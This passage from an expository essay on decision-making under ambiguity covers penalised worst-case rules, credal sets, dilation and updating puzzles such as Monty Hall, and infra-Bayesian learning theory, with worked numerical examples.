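| 10 | 0.38 | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.27 | −0.66 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.007 | −1.97 | 0.65 | −1.31 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The decision-maker acts as an ordinary Bayesian when the penalty θ is very high, and considers only the worst outcome when θ is near zero. Her decision about this bet changes at a θ of about 6.1.

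At θ = 10, the penalty leads her to accept the bet even though it loses money on average at the chance of winning Nature picks. If she had used a credal set containing every chance from 0.38 to 0.62, Nature would have picked 0.38 without a penalty and she would have refused. The penalty makes a distribution count less the further it is from the baseline, whereas the ordinary worst-case rule counts a distribution at the edge of Γ as much as one in the middle.

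A penalised opponent also makes people more cautious when the stakes rise. At θ = 10, a bet that wins 6 or loses 4 is worth about −0.20, so the person who accepts the small bet refuses one twice as large. This violates certainty-independence, because the small bet is an equal mixture of the large one and a sure zero. With a fixed credal set and no penalty, doubling the stakes doubles the worst-case value, so its sign can't change.

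### Could Nature's choice survive the evidence?

At θ = 1, the decision maker acts as if her chance of winning were 0.7 per cent. If she has watched the same game many times and seen about half the players win, that belief would be absurd. Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, made this kind of objection to economists who used worst cases to advise central banks. He considered minimax a shortcut to a prior worth examining, but wrote that the implied beliefs sometimes "obviously make no sense", in which case an adviser should discard them.

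Hansen and Sargent set θ with a statistical test. In the test, a statistician has a record of past plays and must decide whether it came from the baseline or from Nature's distribution. She picks whichever makes the record more likely. The average of her two error rates is the *detection-error probability*. It is close to 50 per cent if the two distributions are hard to tell apart from the data, and close to zero if they are easy to tell apart. The decision maker chooses a minimum for this probability, say 10 per cent, and keeps θ high enough that the probability doesn't fall below it.

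For the bet, the answer depends on how long the record is. After ten plays, the detection-error probability is 34 per cent at θ = 10 and 22 per cent at θ = 5, so the decision maker may use either value and can still justify refusing. After a hundred plays, it is 11 per cent at θ = 10 but less than 1 per cent at θ = 5, so she has to give up the lower value and accepts the bet. Nature still chooses a pessimistic distribution, but one that her data could not reliably rule out. The 10 per cent threshold is a matter of judgement, but it is easier to discuss than a bare value of θ.

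This reply does not address Sims's other complaint. The studies he reviewed let Nature vary the coefficients of simplified, roughly linear models of the economy. They assumed a particular long-run effect of inflation on output and ignored the floor near zero on nominal interest rates, which matters in a deflation. Sims thought these questions far more important than the coefficients. A detection test can't help with them, because Nature can't choose a possibility that the model leaves out. An adviser might then describe a policy as robust when she has checked it only against minor errors.

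### Several models, all of them wrong

A government planning climate policy may have a dozen climate models. It doesn't know which is best, and it knows that they all simplify the climate. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) separate these two worries in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. They wrote a first draft in 2019, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in June 2025, according to Hansen's website.

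They call the models that the decision maker has reasons for *structured*. All other distributions are *unstructured*, and serve only to represent ways in which the structured models could be wrong. If $M$ is the set of structured models, the main version of their rule values an act at

$$\min_Q \Big\{E_Q[u] + \theta \min_{P\in M} D(Q\|P)\Big\}.$$

Nature incurs no penalty for choosing a structured model, and the penalty for any other distribution depends on its distance to the nearest one. Swapping the two minimisations makes the calculation simpler, since we can find the penalised value of the act with each structured model as the baseline and take the lowest. With one model in $M$, this is Hansen and Sargent's rule. As θ goes to infinity, it becomes the ordinary worst case over $M$, which is the rule for someone who doesn't worry that all her models might be wrong.

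Suppose the person considering the bet of +3 or −2 has two models, which give a win a probability of 0.45 and 0.55. If she doubts only which model is right, she can use the ordinary worst-case rule, and she accepts the bet because its expected gain is 0.25 under the worse model. If she also suspects that neither model is right and adds a penalty with θ = 10, the value under the worse model falls to about −0.05, and she refuses.

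Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support the rule with axioms, and they take $M$ as given instead of inferring it from choices. This avoids the confusion over what the set means, because $M$ represents the person's information and θ represents her fear that it is inadequate. They also show that certainty-independence would rule out this fear, so they weaken that axiom.

### Keeping the set without the opponent

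A person can accept a credal set without accepting that she should prepare for its worst member. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) compares the worst-case rule with two others. Under *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, an act is permissible if it is a Bayes act for at least one distribution in Γ. Under *maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, an act is permissible unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in Γ.

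Their example fits an Ellsberg urn in which the chance of red is between 25 and 75 per cent. The options are a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is red, a ticket that pays $100 if it is black, and $40 for certain. Each ticket has a worst-case expected value of $25, so the worst-case rule selects the $40. E-admissibility excludes the $40 and permits either ticket, because at least one ticket is worth $50 or more whatever the chance of red. Maximality permits all three options, since neither ticket beats $40 across the whole range.

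Hurwicz's rule can also use a credal set. It weights the lowest expected utility by $\alpha$ and the highest by $1-\alpha$, so each ticket is worth $75 - 50\alpha$ dollars. The rule selects the \$40 if $\alpha$ is above 0.7 and permits either ticket if $\alpha$ is below that.

| Rule | Permissible choices | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $40 | Nothing |
| Hurwicz, α below 0.7 | Either ticket | Which ticket, and the value of α |
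| E-admissibility | Either ticket | Which ticket |
| Maximality | All three | Everything |

The $40 looks like a weak choice, and all four rules would reject it (Hurwicz's for any value of α) if the bettor could toss a fair coin to decide between the tickets. Tossing the coin gives her an even chance of $100 whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50 under every distribution. Walley proved that when Γ is closed and the bettor can mix her options freely, E-admissibility and maximality agree.

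Hurwicz's rule describes people better than worst-case reasoning does in one clear respect. According to Hill, people tend to prefer the *unknown* urn when the balls can have ten colours instead of two. With α = 3/4 and no limits on the unknown urn, a $100 ticket on it is worth $25 however many colours there are. The same ticket on a known urn is worth $50 with two colours, but only $10 with ten. A worst-case reasoner who treats the colours alike never prefers the unknown urn.

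But putting weight on the best case can also lead to bad choices. Nehring retells Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth 0 if there is no god and −10 if there is one. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if none does. If someone considers every distribution possible and uses Hurwicz's rule with equal weights on the best and worst cases, a secular life scores −5 and each faith scores −1, so any faith looks better. Suppose there are 40 faiths and she has no reason to favour one, so she picks at random. Her expected utility is then −10.5 if a god exists and −1 if none does, which is worse in both cases than the −10 and 0 she would get from a secular life.

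E-admissibility permits each of the faiths too, because Γ contains some distribution that favours it. Nehring observes that a faith is better than a secular life only if its god has a probability above 5 per cent, and 40 rival gods can't all be that probable. He takes this as a reason to choose the secular life, which the worst-case rule also selects. His argument depends on the list of options, since it fails if only one faith is available. Minimax regret also depends on the list, because an option nobody chooses can change the decision.

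Sims argues that worst-case reasoning exposes people to a *Dutch book*, a series of deals that is certain to lose money. Suppose the bettor owns both $100 tickets on the urn and a dealer offers $35 for each. Valued alone, each ticket is worth $25 to her, so she sells both and gets $70 for a pair that was certain to pay $100. Schervish and colleagues prove that none of their three rules leads to a sure loss if the person compares each bet with not betting. If several bets together lose in every state, then under each distribution in Γ, at least one of them has a negative expected value, and she would not have preferred that bet to nothing. Selling the tickets is a different comparison, because the bettor ignores the other ticket, which hedges the one she is selling. If she considered both sales together, she would keep the tickets.

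When E-admissibility or maximality permits several acts, the person still has to do something. She can keep to the status quo, postpone the decision, or choose at random. Levi applies a second test to the acts that pass the first, such as comparing their worst results. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) uses one credal set to define two rankings. A preference is *objectively rational* if every distribution in the set supports it, and *subjectively rational* if it follows from the worst-case rule. The imagined opponent then matters only in the cases that the evidence leaves open. The worst-case rule can still select an act that is not E-admissible, such as the $40 when tossing a coin isn't an option.

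Hill instead favours using several sets, one inside another. The smaller sets reflect even the judgements a person holds with little confidence, while the larger ones reflect only those she is surest of. The more she has at stake, the larger the set she uses. For the bet of +3 or −2, she might use chances of winning from 45 to 55 per cent, which give a worst-case value of 0.25, and accept. For a bet of +300 or −200, she might use 30 to 70 per cent, which gives a worst-case value of −50, and refuse. The sets describe what she believes and how firmly, and her choice of set for a given stake reflects her caution.

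## Why can new information make a worst-case reasoner worse off?

Even with a credal set Γ of the right size, a worst-case reasoner still needs a rule for revising it when evidence arrives. A Bayesian with one distribution *conditions* on what she observes by dropping the cases that the observation excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Conditioning every distribution in Γ is the obvious extension of this rule, but it can leave a worst-case reasoner with a poorer guarantee than she had before she looked, whatever she observes.

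### A test strip that nobody has studied

Among patients with a certain rash, 60 per cent have an allergy ($Y=1$) and the rest have an infection ($Y=0$). A doctor must name the cause and loses 1 if she is wrong. She can first use a test strip that turns blue ($X=0$) or red ($X=1$), but nobody knows how the colour relates to the cause. Γ therefore contains every joint distribution of colour and cause in which the probability of an allergy is 0.6. Grünwald and Halpern use the same problem with 2/3 in place of 0.6.

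Without the strip, saying "allergy" every time guarantees an error rate of 0.4. No plan that uses the strip's colour can guarantee a lower rate, because the colour might be unrelated to the cause.

Suppose the strip turns blue. Under one member of Γ, only infected patients turn it blue, so this patient certainly has an infection. Under another, only allergic patients turn it blue, so the patient certainly has an allergy. Other members give every probability in between, so the probability of an allergy, which was exactly 0.6, can now be anything from 0 to 1. The safe act is then to toss a coin, which has an error rate of 0.5. A red strip has the same effect. A doctor who expects to reason this way would accept an increase of up to 0.1 in the error rate to avoid seeing the colour.

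A Bayesian has no reason to avoid a free observation. She can always act as she would have without it, so on average her expected loss after looking is no higher than before.

### Dilation and time inconsistency

When the range widens from 0.6 to everything between 0 and 1, whichever colour appears, this is called *dilation*. It isn't always a fault. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates it with a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias $p$. Before the tosses, the probability that the two coins match is $\frac12 p + \frac12(1-p) = \frac12$, whatever $p$ is. Once the observer sees the fair coin land heads, the probability of a match is the probability that the second coin lands heads, which is $p$. The range widens to everything between 0 and 1 because the observer knows nothing about $p$.

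Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied dilation in 1993. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) cites their theorem that if an observation dilates an event, Γ must contain a distribution under which the two are independent. This is easy to see when Γ is convex and there are two colours. If the lowest probability of an allergy falls after either colour, some member of Γ makes an allergy less likely after blue, and another makes it less likely after red and so more likely after blue. As a mixture of the two shifts gradually from one to the other, the association between colour and allergy changes sign, so it must be zero for some mixture. The doctor's trouble comes from not knowing which colour makes an allergy more likely.

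Her other problem is *time inconsistency*. Before looking, her best plan is to say "allergy" after either colour, but she knows that once she looks, she will prefer to toss a coin. This also breaks what Savage called the sure-thing principle: if she would prefer the coin whether she sees blue or red, she should prefer it now. Schervish and colleagues point out that the worst-case rule violates this principle and that such rules lead to incoherent choices in some multi-step problems.

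### An early bookie and a late one

Grünwald and Halpern (2007) argue in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* that the doctor seems inconsistent because she has switched games. As with the stallholder's morning sky, the games differ in when the bookie picks a distribution from Γ. An early bookie picks before anyone sees the strip, and a late bookie picks after seeing the colour.

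The doctor's minimax plan is her saddle-point strategy against the early bookie, whose best choice is to make colour and cause independent. She loses 0.4. Against the late bookie, her saddle-point strategy is to condition every member of Γ and then take the safe act. He sees the colour and then makes the two causes equally likely, so she loses 0.5. A doctor who plays the same game throughout does not change her mind, because against the late bookie she would plan from the start to toss a coin.

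In the late game, the bookie sees the strip as well as the doctor, and he can gain more from it than she does. Her offer of 0.1 not to look therefore makes sense only if hiding the strip from her also hides it from him. If he still sees the colour, not looking doesn't help her. If she always says "allergy", he can pick a distribution that makes an infection certain after that colour, and she loses 1.

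The late bookie can also contradict the one fact the doctor has. He could make an infection certain after blue and also after red, which would mean that nobody has an allergy. No member of Γ does both. A test result does not change what caused the rash, so the early bookie is the better model here. The late bookie suits cases where a real opponent sees the observation before acting, as when a fraudster learns which payments a bank has flagged.

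Conditioning every member of the set can also discard evidence about which member is right. In another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, recast here with its small parameter set to 0.1, a doctor has lost the leaflet for a strip and doesn't know which of two versions it is. With the first version, 90 per cent of patients turn the strip blue. Of these, 90 per cent have an allergy, compared with 10 per cent of those who turn it red. The second version has the colours swapped. With either version, 82 per cent of patients have an allergy, so always saying "allergy" loses 0.18. After a blue strip, conditioning leaves two possible probabilities of an allergy, 0.9 and 0.1, and the safe act is again a coin toss. The conditioned set omits the evidence that blue is nine times as likely with the first version as with the second.

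### When to condition and when to ignore

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a general form of the condition that removes the conflict. Γ is *rectangular* if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the colours from one member, the probabilities of the causes after blue from another, and those after red from a third. The late bookie then has no combination that the early one lacks. Grünwald and Halpern prove that for a rectangular set, any rule that is safe after each observation is also a safe plan. The converse also holds if every member gives every observation a positive probability.

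Suppose trials show that between 30 and 50 per cent of strips turn blue, that 70 to 90 per cent of patients with a blue strip have an allergy, and that 20 to 40 per cent of those with a red one do. If every combination of these figures is possible, Γ is rectangular. Without the strip, the probability of an allergy could be anything from 0.35 to 0.65, and the lowest error rate the doctor can guarantee is 0.5, by tossing a coin. With the strip, she says "allergy" after blue and "infection" after red, and her error rate is at most 0.37.

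Ignoring the observation is optimal under a different condition. For every distribution of causes that Γ allows, Γ must also contain a joint distribution that has the same distribution of causes and makes colour and cause independent. Nature can then make the strip useless without changing the distribution of causes, so the doctor loses nothing by ignoring it. The unstudied strip meets this condition.

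Grünwald and Halpern also test whether updates are calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives rain a 10 per cent chance, it rains about one time in ten. A doctor who conditions on the unstudied strip gives every patient a probability of allergies "between 0 and 1", although she knows that exactly 60 per cent of them have allergies. If Γ is convex, any update that is calibrated and no wider than necessary amounts to conditioning on some grouping of the observations. Here the right grouping puts blue and red together, which means ignoring the colour.

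### Monty Hall as a game against the host

The safest plan doesn't always come from such a grouping. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind each of three doors, with goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to show a goat and lets her switch to the other closed door. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the other doors, and she doesn't know how he chooses.

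Let $r$ be the probability that he opens door 3 in that case. Once he has opened it, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is

$$\frac{r/3}{r/3 + 1/3} = \frac{r}{1+r},$$

which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The range is the same if he opens door 2, so a probability of exactly 1/3 dilates whatever he does. De Cooman and Zaffalon (2004), in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, keep every host strategy in the set and find no strict preference for switching that holds under all of them. A host who opens door 3 whenever he can makes the two closed doors equally likely once he has opened it.

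A contestant who plans ahead should always switch. She then wins whenever her first pick was wrong, which happens two-thirds of the time whatever the host does.

Conditioning does worse if she must announce probabilities and is scored by log loss. The range for door 1 now includes 1/2, so the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected loss gives each closed door a probability of 1/2. This is the common wrong answer to the puzzle, and its expected loss is 1 bit. Announcing 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for the other closed door has an expected loss of 0.918 bits against every host.

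Grünwald and Halpern add a small cost for switching. Suppose the contestant loses 1 if she misses the car and pays 0.01 whenever she switches:

| How she treats the open door | What she does | Guaranteed expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Always switches | 0.343 |
| Conditions on it under every host strategy | Switches half the time | 0.505 |
| Ignores which door it is | Stays | 0.667 |

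There are only two ways to group the host's moves, separately or together, and neither leads to the best plan.

### Updating on a message of unknown origin

*Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) extends this game to any finite set of outcomes with known probabilities. A quizmaster sees the outcome and sends the contestant a message naming a set of outcomes that must include the true one. The contestant then announces a forecast.

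In one example, a quizmaster rolls a fair die and can say either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". A listener who hears "1 to 4" might give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. Under log loss, the safest forecast gives 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each. By symmetry, 3 and 4 also get 1/6 each after the other message, so the quizmaster's choice of message can't affect the listener's loss. The expected loss is 1.330 nats, compared with 1.386 for the even forecast.

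The general rule for log loss is that each outcome should have the same probability after every message that includes it. (Messages that the quizmaster never sends need a separate condition.) Van Ommen and colleagues call this *reverse coarsening at random*. Simple conditioning on a message is correct under ordinary *coarsening at random*, which instead requires each message to be equally likely under every outcome it includes. Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that this condition does not often hold. In Monty Hall, the host must open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and door 2 when it is behind door 3. The condition would therefore require him to open both doors whenever the car is behind door 1, which is impossible because he opens only one. Judy Benjamin had a similar difficulty with the radio message because she did not know how the officer chose what to say.

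In the earlier examples, the safest distribution changed with the loss. Van Ommen and colleagues show when it does not. They exclude messages that lie inside other messages, and problems that split into unconnected parts. The quizmaster's best strategy is then the same for a wide class of losses that treat the outcomes alike, whatever the outcomes' probabilities, if and only if every message names exactly two outcomes or the messages have an exchange property. This property means that if we remove from one message an outcome that a second message lacks, we can always replace it with one that only the second has and get another permitted message. Monty Hall meets both conditions.

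This agreement disappears if we replace door 3 with two smaller doors, each with a 1/6 chance of hiding the car, which the host always opens together. Under log loss, door 1 still gets a probability of 1/3 whether the host opens door 2 or the two small doors. Under the Brier score, it gets 0.378 if the host opens the small doors and 0.282 if he opens door 2.

For Kelly gamblers, the payouts don't matter either, whatever the messages are. The quizmaster can't change how often each outcome occurs, so he can't use unequal payouts to hurt the gambler, as Nature can in the die lottery.

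Van Ommen and colleagues suggest that when the choice of loss function doesn't change the updated probabilities, those probabilities express what a cautious person should believe. This is a stronger reason to treat them as beliefs than a guarantee under a single loss function, because the same distribution works for many decisions. But the distribution still doesn't describe any particular host. If the host always opens door 3 when he can, the probability of door 1 is 1/2 after he opens door 3 and zero after he opens door 2, so 1/3 is correct only on average over many shows.

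### What each repair costs

The simplest fix is to make a plan before any evidence arrives and keep to it. The doctor with the unstudied strip says "allergy" whatever its colour and keeps her guarantee of 0.4. As Grünwald and Halpern observe, this amounts to choosing a single distribution, Nature's best choice, and conditioning it on the evidence in the usual way. That distribution depends on the loss, so she may need a different one for her next decision. Plans that cover many observations are also hard to make, since twenty strips can show more than a million combinations of colours.

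The guarantee of 0.4 is also an average over all patients. In the worst case, every patient with a blue strip has an infection, and the doctor misdiagnoses them all. Tossing a coin has a higher average error rate, but it keeps the rate at 0.5 for each colour, so a patient with a blue strip could reasonably prefer it.

Epstein and Schneider solve this by allowing only rectangular sets. They proved that if Γ is rectangular and every member gives every observation a positive probability, a worst-case reasoner is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that if she prefers one rule to another after every possible observation, she also prefers it beforehand. Conversely, they proved that a rectangular set can represent the beliefs of anyone whose worst-case preferences are consistent in this way.

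When someone's information doesn't form a rectangular set, enlarging the set to make it rectangular discards some of that information. The smallest rectangular set that contains the doctor's Γ is the set of *all* joint distributions of colour and cause. She then tosses a coin both before and after seeing the strip, so she no longer changes her mind, but only because she has discarded the fact that 60 per cent of patients have allergies. Rectangularity also depends on what she will observe, so a set that is rectangular for one test may not be for another.

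Peter Walley kept conditioning as the update rule and showed that it is right under maximality, which rules out an act only if some alternative beats it under every distribution. After a blue strip, a doctor who uses maximality may still say "allergy", but she may also say "infection" or toss a coin, and she can't use her beliefs to choose among these options.

Other rules avoid dilation by shrinking the set. One simple rule keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability. For the unstudied strip, those are the distributions in which every strip turns blue, so the probability of an allergy stays at 0.6. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as one motive for studying such rules, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* proves that two well-known alternatives, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, never give wider ranges than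 conditioning every member of the set.

The same rule fails for the doctor who lost the leaflet. Whichever colour the strip turns, she keeps only the version that usually turns that colour, and her probability of an allergy rises from 0.82 to 0.9. Suppose she has a ticket that pays 1 if the patient has an allergy. A dealer could buy it from her for 0.83 before the test and sell it back to her for 0.89 afterwards, so she is certain to lose 0.06.

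Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed another update rule in 1993, in which what would have happened after other observations still counts. When the strip turns blue, the doctor compares complete plans that differ only in what she does after blue, and she judges them by their worst expected loss over the original Γ. Suppose she would have said "allergy" after red. If she says "allergy" after blue with probability $q$, her worst expected loss is

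$$0.4 + 0.6(1-q).$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.7 and always saying "allergy" gives 0.4, so she keeps to her original plan without having to commit to it in advance. Infra-Bayesianism uses the same idea, but makes the loss at stake in the excluded cases part of the belief.

The price is that her treatment of one patient can depend on what would have happened with a strip of the other colour. Suppose she refers every patient with a red strip to a hospital, and each referral counts as a loss of $c$. Her best response to a *blue* strip then depends on $c$:

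| Loss from each referral after red | Probability that she says "allergy" after blue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | Any probability is equally good |

In the last row, the worst case is that every strip turns red, so nothing she does after a blue strip affects the guarantee. Two doctors who have the same credal set, see the same blue strip and face the same loss from a wrong answer can therefore treat their patients differently if they have different arrangements for patients whose strips turn red.

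## How does infra-Bayesianism limit what the opponent may do?

The doctor who kept to her plan after a blue strip had to remember what a red one would have led to. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in August 2020, makes that memory part of the belief. Their main aim, though, was a theory of learning for a reasoner much smaller than the world she is learning about.

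### A world too big to be a hypothesis

Bayesian learning theory usually assumes *realisability*, meaning that the true environment is among the reasoner's hypotheses. Her prior gives it some weight, which evidence can raise. AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, introduced infra-Bayesianism with the question of what she should do when none of the hypotheses she can consider describes her environment exactly. In AXRP's episode 14 (2022), Kosoy discussed the problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and seeing the results, and thought that researchers in that field had rarely studied it.

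Realisability fails partly because nobody can store a model of every atom, and partly for a logical reason. If the world contains the reasoner, a complete model of the world includes a model of her, and she could look up its prediction of her next act and do something else. Kosoy adds that realisability would remain a problem even if the reasoner stood outside the world, because the world may contain other agents as complex as she is. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) counts it as a failure of realisability whether the reasoner cannot consider the true environment or merely does not.

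In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied the theory under Kosoy, gives an example of a learner that does well under all its hypotheses but very badly when they are all false. The learner repeatedly chooses between a penalized action and a penalty-free one, and sees a digit after each choice. Under all its hypotheses, the digits are independent draws whose odds depend only on the latest action. It takes the penalized action for as long as the digits alternate perfectly (0, 1, 0, 1), and switches permanently to the penalty-free action when the pattern breaks. Whatever the odds, it takes the penalized action at most about 2.2 times on average, so its regret is tiny under every hypothesis. But in a world where the digits do alternate, it takes the penalized action forever.

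Adding hypotheses only changes which sequences the learner can fail on. Suppose the learner considers every source of digits with finitely many internal states. Its policy can still fail on a sequence that no such source produces, such as the one with a 0 at every square-free position and a 1 everywhere else. (A number is square-free if no square above 1 divides it.) Matolcsi admits that nobody has a reason to build a learner with such a flaw, but he argues that low regret inside the hypothesis class doesn't rule out the flaw.

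Bayesians have a partial answer. *Solomonoff induction* gives weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to simpler ones. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a normalised version learns to predict the digits that follow a computable rule, even when the other digits follow no such rule. The unnormalised version can fail at this. But no computer can run either version. Kosoy argues that a version a computer could run would be justified only if the universe were simple and took little computation to simulate, and that simulating it takes a lot. Her alternative assumes only that the universe has some simple properties that a reasoner can compute with little computation and exploit.

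### Laws instead of worlds

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set containing every distribution that obeys some regularity, such as "every fourth digit is 1". Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes each hypothesis as a law that binds Nature, a malevolent deity it calls Murphy, who knows the learner's whole policy. The learner tries to find out which laws bind Murphy and doesn't need a complete description of the world.

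The square-free sequence obeys the law about fourth digits, because 4 divides every fourth position. Suppose a learner loses 1 for each wrong guess and its policy is deterministic, so Nature can foresee every guess. If this law is the only limit on Nature, the learner can be sure of getting a quarter of the digits right by guessing 1 at every fourth position. A learner with low regret against the law must do about as well in the long run on *every* sequence that obeys it. If it did much worse on the square-free sequence, Nature could choose that sequence and the learner's regret would be high.

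So the learner has a modest guarantee even in a world that none of its hypotheses fully describes. On this sequence, the guarantee still allows the learner to guess 0 every time, which gets every fourth digit wrong but is right about 61 per cent of the time, the share of numbers that are square-free. Dice would help here, as they helped the stallholder. If Nature can't foresee the rolls, the guarantee under the law rises to 62.5 per cent, which is just high enough to rule out always guessing 0.

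The reasoner doesn't know which law holds, so she gives each law $\Gamma_i$ an ordinary prior probability $w_i$. An act with utility $u$ is then worth

$$V = \sum_i w_i \min_{P\in\Gamma_i} E_P[u].$$

For each law, nature chooses the worst distribution that the law allows, but it does not control the weights on the laws. The result is the ordinary Bayesian average if every law allows exactly one distribution, and the worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler if there is only one law.

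Kosoy notes that we can also treat the whole prior as a single hypothesis. The sum of the minima equals the minimum over all mixtures $\sum_i w_i P_i$, with each $P_i$ taken from its own $\Gamma_i$. These mixtures form one credal set, so choosing a prior over laws is a way to choose how large that set is. For example, if someone gives a weight of 0.99 to a precise forecast and 0.01 to "anything can happen", every distribution in her set assigns each event a probability within 0.01 of her forecast.

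### What the excluded cases were worth

A credal set alone isn't enough once evidence arrives, because conditioning each member can undo a good plan. Kosoy and Appel replace each distribution with an *a-measure*, a pair $(m,b)$. Here $m$ gives each outcome a weight that is never negative, but the weights need not add up to 1, and $b$ is a constant that is also never negative. The value of an act under the pair is

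$$\sum_x m(x)u(x) + b.$$

Before any evidence, $m$ is a probability distribution and $b$ is zero. When an observation arrives, the reasoner deletes the outcomes it rules out but doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. She adds to $b$ the expected utility her plan would have earned in the deleted outcomes.

The doctor with the unstudied test strip plans to say "allergy" after either colour, and a correct diagnosis counts as 1. The strip turns blue. If only allergic patients turn it blue, the weight on an allergy is 0.6, the weight on an infection is zero, and the constant is zero because "allergy" would have been wrong after red. Saying "allergy" is then worth 0.6. If only infected patients turn it blue, the weight on an allergy is zero, the weight on an infection is 0.4, and the constant is 0.6 because "allergy" would have been right after red. Saying "allergy" is then worth $0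 + 0.6$, and it is worth 0.6 under every other member of the set. Tossing a coin is worth 0.3 in the first case, so the doctor keeps to her plan. This agrees with Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 rule.

The example of the doctor who lost her leaflet shows why scaling and the constant must be used together. Under version 1 of her strip, 81 per cent of patients turn it blue and have an allergy, 9 per cent turn it blue and have an infection, 1 per cent turn it red and have an allergy, and 9 per cent turn it red and have an infection. Version 2 swaps the colours. The table gives the value of each diagnosis after a blue strip, assuming she would have diagnosed an allergy after a red one.

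| How she updates | "Allergy": version 1, version 2 | "Infection": version 1, version 2 | Safest act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions each version | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | Toss a coin |
| Keeps the weights but no constant | 0.81, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.09 | Say "infection" |
| Keeps the weights and the constant | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.10, 0.90 | Say "allergy" |

The middle row is the worst of the three. A blue strip is nine times as likely under version 1, so the weights under version 2 are small, which makes its values low. The minimum therefore falls on version 2, and the doctor prepares for the version her evidence made less likely. The constant corrects this, because under version 2 her plan would have done well in the red cases she didn't see.

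An *infradistribution* is a closed, convex set of a-measures, scaled so that the worst-case value is 0 for a payoff of 0 in every outcome and 1 for a payoff of 1 in every outcome. Kosoy and Appel also add every pair that is at least as good as some member for every payoff between 0 and 1, which never changes the worst-case value of such a payoff. An ordinary credal set gives the special case they call *crisp*, in which worst-case values depend only on pairs where $m$ is a probability distribution and the constant is zero.

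Other methods also use constants of this kind. In Hansen and Sargent's, for example, the opponent's penalty for choosing a distribution $Q$ is θ times the relative entropy, which is a constant attached to $Q$. Kosoy compares such infradistributions to fuzzy sets. With a crisp set, the reasoner has a guarantee only if the true distribution is a member, but in general the guarantee can vary with the true distribution.

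Infradistributions also allow more moderate behaviour than credal sets do. If a bettor has a credal set and utility linear in money, and is offered a single bet, she does best to stake either nothing or all she can. In an example of Kosoy's, the infradistribution comes from two a-measures, one with a weight of 3 on outcome 0 and the other with a weight of 1 on outcome 1. The bettor has half a dollar and can bet at even odds. If she stakes $x$ on outcome 1, the two values are $3(\frac12-x)$ and $\frac12+x$. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at $x = \frac14$, so her best stake is a quarter of a dollar, which has a value of $\frac34$.

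A credal set can be a claim about the world, but it is hard to say which facts would make 3 the right weight for an outcome, as in that example. One reader raised this question with Kosoy. When the weights and constants result from an update, their origin is clear. But an infradistribution that someone holds from the start may only describe how she chooses, like the sets Gilboa and Schmeidler derive from preferences.

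### How the weights on laws change

The reasoner also has to revise her prior over laws. For each law, let $V_i(1)$ be its worst value if everything after the observation is worth 1, and $V_i(0)$ its worst value if everything after it is worth 0. Both include the constants. The updated weight is proportional to

$$w_i\,\big(V_i(1) - V_i(0)\big).$$

When the law allows only one distribution, the constant cancels and the difference equals the probability of the observation, so this is Bayes's rule. For the unstudied strip, the difference is $0.6 - 0 = 0.6$.

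The learner gives a law less weight when that law would have allowed Nature to do harm and Nature didn't. Matolcsi's learner, for example, begins by guessing digits at random and finds that some guesses are right. If Nature had been free to choose every digit and could foresee the guesses, all of them would have been wrong, so the learner can drop the hypothesis that no law holds. It must still be cautious, because Nature might follow a pattern for a while in order to break it later.

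Infra-Bayesian updating has the same drawback as the 1993 rule, because its constants depend on the utility function and on the plan for cases that did not occur. An infra-Bayesian therefore has to know both before she can update, whereas a Bayesian can update first and decide what she wants afterwards.

### The meteor

A reader of Kosoy and Appel's first posts worried about how someone who guards against the worst case would deal with catastrophes. For example, a person learning which slot machine pays best might have to think all the time about a meteor that could kill her at any moment.

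Defenders of the theory answered that she need not. She can give 95 per cent weight to the game running normally and 5 per cent to a law under which anything could happen. If every act is equally hopeless under that law, it adds the same amount to every act's score and doesn't affect her choice. The same is true of an event that would make everything wonderful whatever she does.

The reader replied that a meteor doesn't make all acts equal, because there would still be time for a tearful goodbye. For example, on an ordinary day, going to work might be worth 10 and staying home to call one's parents 9.9. If a meteor is coming, work is worth 0 and the call is worth 1.

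| What the reasoner believes | Work | Call | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law that allows both cases | 0 | 1 | Call |
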